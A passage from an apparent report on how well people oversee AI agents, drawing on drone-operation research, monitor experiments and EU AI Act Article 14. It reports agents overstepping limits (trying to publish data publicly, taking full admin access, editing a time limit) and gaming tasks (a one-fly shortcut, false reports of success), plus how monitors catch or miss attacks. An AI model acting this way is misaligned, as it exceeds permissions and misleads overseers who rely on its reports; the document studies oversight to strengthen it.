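People can also miss a defect while paying attention, because they cannot think of a test that would expose it. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed a much smaller share of the silent defects than advanced programmers did. Researchers running drone experiments usually tell participants what a failure looks like, so those experiments provide little evidence about this kind of miss.

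### Six differences between drones and agents

Critics of the comparison can point to several differences between drone operation and AI agents, some of which make oversight easier and some harder. These differences do not all count against the same part of the argument.

| Difference | Effect on oversight | What it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers can pause, search and reread a trace | Easier | The diagnosis, for misses caused by brief lapses |
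| Much review happens after the work is finished | Easier to find defects, harder to prevent harm | The diagnosis in part, and remedies for live watching |
| Agents' failures have no fixed signature | Harder | Remedies that rely on known patterns |
| Agents produce text faster than anyone reads | Harder | Remedies that add information |
| Overseers are often untrained and busy | Harder | Remedies that need spare attention or an organization |
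| Software can inspect every step | Easier, for dangers the software recognizes | The case for improving displays, but not the diagnosis |

### Rereading and reviewing later

Researchers have measured the vigilance decrement mostly with brief signals, so it should matter less for agents' traces, which people can reread. A drone pilot who looks away for five seconds may miss something that never reappears, but a command that deletes a file stays in the trace. However, rereading helps only people who have a reason to do it and know what to look for. The participants studied by Dissanayake and colleagues could reread the finished code and still missed most of the silent defects.

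Similarly, a pause button helps only if the user can tell what the agent has done and when to stop it, as Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy*. The user also has to be watching, but one person told Dissanayake and colleagues about scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background.

Passi and Singh observed researchers reviewing agents' completed work at a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to calculate averages for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer passed, and the researchers at first thought the agent had succeeded. They discovered the shortcut only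 when they examined how it had reached its answer.

Suppose the light makes five flies speed up by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 millimeters per second. The average is 6, so an agent that uses only the third fly gets the right answer, while one that uses only the first is wrong by 4. Someone who checks only the answer will miss the shortcut in some runs, but a reviewer who reads the calculation can catch it in all of them.

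The researchers could examine the method without having to act before the agent's next step. Breaks and rotation, which counter declining attention during live watching, matter less in this kind of review, although someone who reviews many finished tasks can also tire. However, some harm is already done by the time of the review. Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that agents' failures leave people fewer opportunities to intervene.

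### Failures without a signature

When a drone's engine stops, the drone always loses torque and then height, so designers can build an alarm for that pattern and instructors can teach it. Agents' failures vary much more. In another task at the laboratory, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was moving. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The code still runs without errors, and the graph still looks plausible.

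Passi and Singh also describe the AI Scientist, an agent made by Sakana AI. When its experiments exceeded their time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Learning to recognize this failure would not help an overseer notice the mislabeled frames.

This variety makes planted test items less promising for agents than for baggage screening, because in visual search experiments the benefit depended on which targets researchers planted. But some failures recur. Broken constraints and false reports of success were both common in the logs Tang and colleagues studied, so trainers could plant those.

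Displays that show relationships between variables may be better at revealing unfamiliar failures. The laboratory's lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, checks an analysis by plotting the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates these legs, so if the lines do not alternate, something earlier in the analysis is wrong, whatever the cause. Ecological displays also show relationships that must hold if the system is working. But the leg plot would not reveal labels that are off by one frame, because the legs would still appear to alternate.

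### Too much text and too little time

Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. At 238 words per minute, the reading speed that Long and colleagues cite, a person would need about 30 minutes to read them all.

This volume adds to the evidence that workload limits supervision, and it counts against remedies that only show people more. Passi and Singh recommend transparency that is "actionable, not exhaustive", meaning that it shows the cues that reveal a failure while someone can still intervene. Someone has to choose those cues in advance, which is difficult when failures don't follow a fixed pattern.

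A remote pilot has training and a shift set aside for supervision. The user of an agent mainly wants a task done and, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, has to judge whether each step is safe while pursuing that goal. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that agents let people work outside their expertise, where they may be unable to judge the result. Even among 21 experienced users of coding agents in a survey reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 13 were concerned about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 about losing their understanding of their own code.

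Rotation, handover briefings and refresher training need an organization to run them, so they are of little use to a developer working alone. But an overseer's lack of training does not make the problems found in the drone experiments less relevant. Many participants were students doing several tasks at once, so they may resemble an agent's typical overseer more closely than professional pilots do.

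### Software that inspects every step

An automated monitor can read every command an agent issues, together with the user's instructions, whereas a simple engine alarm only compares a sensor reading with a threshold. In Anthropic's experiment, the monitor stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. For dangers like these, improving the monitor may help more than improving the person's display. The testers stopped only a small share of the commands, which is still consistent with the view that people supervise such systems poorly.

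However, a monitor may miss what it was not set to look for. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* warns that AI models given one task can omit hazards they would otherwise report. Anthropic's monitor looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It is not designed to flag a program that ignores refunds or an analysis that relies on one fly. Other software might catch those errors, but only if it has a suitable test or a clear account of what the user wanted.

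Improving a monitor can also make it miss attacks it used to catch. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into coding sessions, and Anthropic used the results to improve its monitor. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

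The drone research therefore gives good reason to expect that people will miss problems when they watch agents or approve their actions, and weaker reason to expect this when they review finished work. Designers cannot assume that its remedies will work with agents without testing them. The research does not settle what people should do, and three publications from July and August 2026 give different answers.

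### Redesigning agents for their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's irony of automation to agents, arguing that people who rely on agents for long periods lose the judgment and skill they need to supervise them. They also predict, but do not measure, that training could make this worse. A tired overseer approves plans that merely sound fluent, and developers treat the approvals as signs of success. Training on those approvals then makes agents' summaries more confident and easier to skim, which encourages more careless approval.

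Their remedy is "cognitive scaffolding", which developers and deployers (the organizations that put agents to use) would both provide. Developers would add friction at important moments, for example by asking overseers to record their own view before they see the agent's. They would also group related actions so a person could judge them together. Deployers would schedule breaks, have people regularly do the work without AI, and prevent anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it. If an overseer missed planted errors, the deployer could order a break or retraining.

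Mitchell and colleagues dispute the expectation that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize. This difference makes agents harder to oversee, but it doesn't show that people cannot learn to do it.

Most of the proposed remedies come from other fields. The prompts that Ghosh and colleagues tested on AI-written plans did not significantly outperform no prompt. Some remedies also have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking how long people spend on reviews is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may adapt to the measure. A reviewer who knows that quick approvals look bad can leave the window open longer.

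### Planning for failure

Passi and Singh see failure as an ordinary part of an agent's work. An agent has to turn a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can go wrong at either stage. They call this the "goal-plan-execution gap", and expect better agents to fail less often but still to fail. Organizations should therefore decide in advance which errors they can tolerate, which records to keep and who will repair the damage.

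In their account, people can intervene effectively only if they know enough about the agent, can observe its work and have enough control over it. Companies tend to focus on intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent did. The user can then become a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for someone blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent.

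To avoid this, Passi and Singh want developers to let users click on part of an output and see the steps behind it. They want deployers to give named people the authority to halt an agent, revoke its access or order the work redone. They also want deployers to secure the right to inspect logs and to have outsiders investigate after an incident.

Better instructions can prevent some failures, but writing them takes effort, and a user who has to spell out every step gains little from delegating the task. The biology laboratory debated how much of the scientific method to include in its prompts, because short prompts left the agent to fill in the method and long ones risked giving away the solution.

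The main evidence for this view comes from close observation of one laboratory during a project to evaluate agents. It shows how a failure can go unnoticed, but not how often this happens or whether audit rights would reduce harm. A developer working alone also has no deployer to share the responsibility with.

### Leaving routine approvals to software

Anthropic argues that approval prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work, and that its monitor makes these decisions more safely than a typical user. Many users had already given up much of this control. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, including one that deletes files or sends data elsewhere. For those users,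 the realistic alternative to a monitor is often no review.

The company gives examples from its own use. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another session, it had to set up read-only access to billing but chose a role with full administrative control. The monitor blocked both actions. Readers can't tell from such examples how much a monitor misses.

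Anthropic would reserve human oversight for high-stakes changes to production systems. It cites how often users reject plans as evidence that they examine plans more closely than single commands. Other work also supports focusing human effort on plans. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who had agents interview them about missing details, or compared several agents' views to find weak assumptions before any code was written. *Waypoint* (2026) adds that a plan lets people object before the work starts and gives them something to check the result against. In the *Hedwig* survey, 11 of 21 developers preferred check-ins at key milestones.

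Reviewing an agent's plan does not guarantee that people will catch its mistakes, however. He and colleagues found that people who could not edit an agent's plans distrusted flawed plans about as often as correct ones. A plan to average each fly's speed would also have looked right, even if the agent later used data from only one fly.

The three views partly overlap. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks where no judgment is needed, and Passi and Singh do not want users to have to monitor agents continuously. The views differ mainly on what happens to the people who remain responsible. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, so routine approvals do not seem to keep people alert, and removing those approvals may do little harm. Mitchell and colleagues, however, argue that people lose the ability to engage with a system that seldom needs their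 input. Researchers could test this by randomly giving developers either prompts or a monitor for several weeks, then comparing how many errors each group catches in plans and high-stakes changes.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, will require human oversight of systems the Act classifies as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this requirement to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and to August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. According to the National Law Review, the stand-alone systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and were originally due to be covered from August 2, 2026. The regulation gives the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for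 the delay.

Many agents will fall outside Article 14. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably be covered, but one that builds a shop's website generally would not. Systems on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design later changes significantly. At the 2025 seminar, Lauber-Rönsberg noted that the Act does not require private users to oversee AI systems. Where the duty applies, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

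The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies,
- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret its output correctly,
- disregard, override or reverse its output,
- stop it safely.

Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to counter it, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to interfaces and working conditions, which do not depend on awareness alone.

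On paper, Article 14 covers the knowledge, observation, control and intervention that Passi and Singh consider necessary. But they want developers and deployers to share the work, while Article 14 allows oversight measures to come from the provider's design, the deployer's procedures or both. A provider could therefore comply by leaving much of the work to the deployer.

The article does not require a person to approve each action, so Anthropic's approach seems compatible with it as long as people can still follow, override and stop the agent. A monitor could not be the only form of oversight, because the article requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively. It is less clear how much autonomy the Act allows in high-risk uses. Legal scholars at the seminar raised this question, but Langer and colleagues report no answer.

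For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. If each person rejects 40% of false matches and their errors are unrelated, 36% of false matches get past both (0.6 × 0.6), compared with 60% for one person. If the same misleading picture fools both people, the second catches fewer false matches.

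Article 14 does not say how many anomalies overseers must catch for their oversight to count as effective. The legal scholars at the seminar thought setting such a threshold would require a value judgment as well as legal criteria, and called for technical standards. A standard could require providers to test overseers with planted anomalies in realistic work, and to report how many anomalies the overseers catch and how often they object to normal actions.
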